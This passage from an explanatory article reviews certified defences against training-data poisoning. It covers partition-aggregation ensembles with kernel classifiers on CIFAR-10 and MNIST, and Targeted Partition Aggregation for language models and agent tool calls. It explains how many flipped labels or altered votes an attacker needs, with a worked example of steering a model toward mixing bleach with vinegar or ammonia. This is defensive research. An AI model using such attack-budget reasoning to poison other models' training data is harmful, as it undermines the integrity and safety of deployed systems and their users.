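For CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues took image features from a network that Levine and Feizi had trained without labels. They applied kernel regression to these features, which corresponds to training an infinitely wide network with a squared-error loss. The setting $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method smooths its predictions. The next table uses $\lambda = 100$ for CIFAR-10 and $\lambda = 0.1$ for MNIST, both high values for these data sets. Its last column gives the earlier SS-DPA results with ordinary neural networks.

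| Data set | Partitions | Largest radius that vote counts allow | EnsembleCert median, kernel regression | SS-DPA median, ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5 | 219 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 500 | 173 | 392 |
| MNIST | 12 | 6 | 356 | – |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 600 | 82 | 485 |

With 10 partitions, vote counts can never certify more than five flips, yet EnsembleCert certifies a median of 219, which is 26.5% more than the kernel ensemble with 1,000 partitions. With strong smoothing, it may take many flips to change the vote of a classifier trained on 5,000 labels, but it takes far fewer for one trained on only 50, and the white-box certificate gradually approaches SS-DPA's as the partitions get smaller.

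The trend reverses as smoothing weakens, somewhere between $\lambda = 5$ and $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the CIFAR-10 median grows almost in proportion to the number of partitions, because a few flips can change a classifier's vote even when its partition is large. For kernel support vector machines, another classifier in the experiments, the CIFAR-10 median stays roughly constant until the two certificates meet.

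SS-DPA's earlier median of 392 flips on CIFAR-10 is still well above EnsembleCert's 219. The experiments therefore show that heavy partitioning weakens this particular kernel model, but not whether 10 partitions can beat the best ensemble of 1,000.

The medians also cover different inputs. The EnsembleCert paper takes its median over only the correctly classified test images, while Levine and Feizi include all of them, so the real difference is probably larger. The ICLR 2026 workshop poster *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues) instead defines the median over all test images.

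Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tested classifiers without partitioning the training data. A single support vector machine could certify some CIFAR-10 images against up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. On handwritten 1s and 7s, a single kernel regression model kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at an attack size where the best ensemble, with 10 partitions, had fallen to zero. Partitioning makes a proof from vote counts possible, but it can also make the classifiers easier to change.

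These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. A real network's output approaches the kernel method's as the network gets wider, but a small difference could still change a close prediction. To certify finite networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used looser bounds on how training can change a model's parameters. Their method also improved on SS-DPA, but they tested it only on linear classifiers with a small number of partitions. Certification also takes longer than with SS-DPA. For the support vector machines on CIFAR-10, it took between 5 seconds and nearly 2 minutes per image.

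### What this means for rankings and for general poisoning

A ranking based on vote counts can reverse when someone finds a better proof. The kernel ensemble with 10 CIFAR-10 partitions has a radius of at most 5 by vote counts alone and would rank far below the one with 1,000, but EnsembleCert puts it ahead. Certificates from vote counts are still valid and can show that a defence meets a required radius, but not that one ensemble is more robust than another, because the smaller radius may only reflect a looser proof.

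These results also do not carry over to attackers who can insert, delete or alter whole examples, which is the threat that Levine and Feizi designed DPA for. EnsembleCert's calculation needs fixed images, because the images determine how much weight each label has. An attacker who can insert an image could choose one that the classifier weights heavily for the target input. The shared feature network also learns from every training image, so one inserted image could change the features for all the classifiers. A partition could then affect votes other than its own.

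The step that combines the classifiers could still work if someone calculated how many insertions or deletions each classifier withstands. Mohgaonkar and colleagues suggest a similar extension to attacks that alter images but not labels, though they say efficient certificates of this kind for the individual classifiers remain an open problem.

### Ruling out a specified harmful output

A certificate can also give a larger number because it guarantees something weaker. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, from February 2026, introduces Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA) for language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As in DPA, models trained on separate parts of the data vote, in this case on the next token.

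The paper distinguishes two guarantees. Stability means that poisoning cannot change the token at all, which is the same promise as a DPA certificate. Validity means that poisoning cannot produce a particular harmful token $t$. For a prompt $x$ and every training set $\tilde D$ within distance $r$ of $D$,

$$\text{stability:}\quad A_{\tilde D}(x) = A_D(x), \qquad\qquad \text{validity:}\quad A_{\tilde D}(x) \ne t.$$

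Suppose 25 models complete the sentence "Mix the bleach with ...". Ten vote for "water", nine for "vinegar", none for "ammonia", and the other six each choose a different word. One changed vote could make "vinegar" win, so the stability radius is 0. For "ammonia" to win, it has to overtake both "water" and "vinegar". That takes at least seven changed votes, four from "water" and three from "vinegar", which leaves "ammonia" with seven votes and the other two with six each. The validity radius for "ammonia" is therefore 6.

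The 6 and the 0 come from the same votes and describe the same models, so the larger number does not mean a more robust defence. The 6 also applies only to the word the defender named. An attacker might need to change only one vote to make the models recommend mixing bleach with vinegar, which releases toxic chlorine gas. A defender who wants to exclude several words has to use the smallest of their validity radii.

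The two guarantees also behave differently over longer texts. A text changes if any token changes, so it is only as stable as its least stable token. To produce a specific harmful phrase at a given point, the attacker needs every token in it, so ruling out one token rules out that exact phrase, though the attacker might still produce a paraphrase. The calculation must also account for each token's dependence on the earlier ones, because a certificate for the tenth token doesn't apply if poisoning can change the first nine.

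In the paper's experiments, TPA certified that an AI agent's tool calls (its instructions to other software) would stay valid under changes to up to 0.5% of the training data. For models trained on human preferences, the stability guarantee covered eight tokens. It is also easy to misread the paper's radii by one, because it defines a radius as the size of the smallest successful attack, so a radius of 7 guarantees safety against only six changes.

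The main practical obstacle is speed, because every model in the ensemble has to run for each token. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes generation considerably faster but weakens the guarantees.
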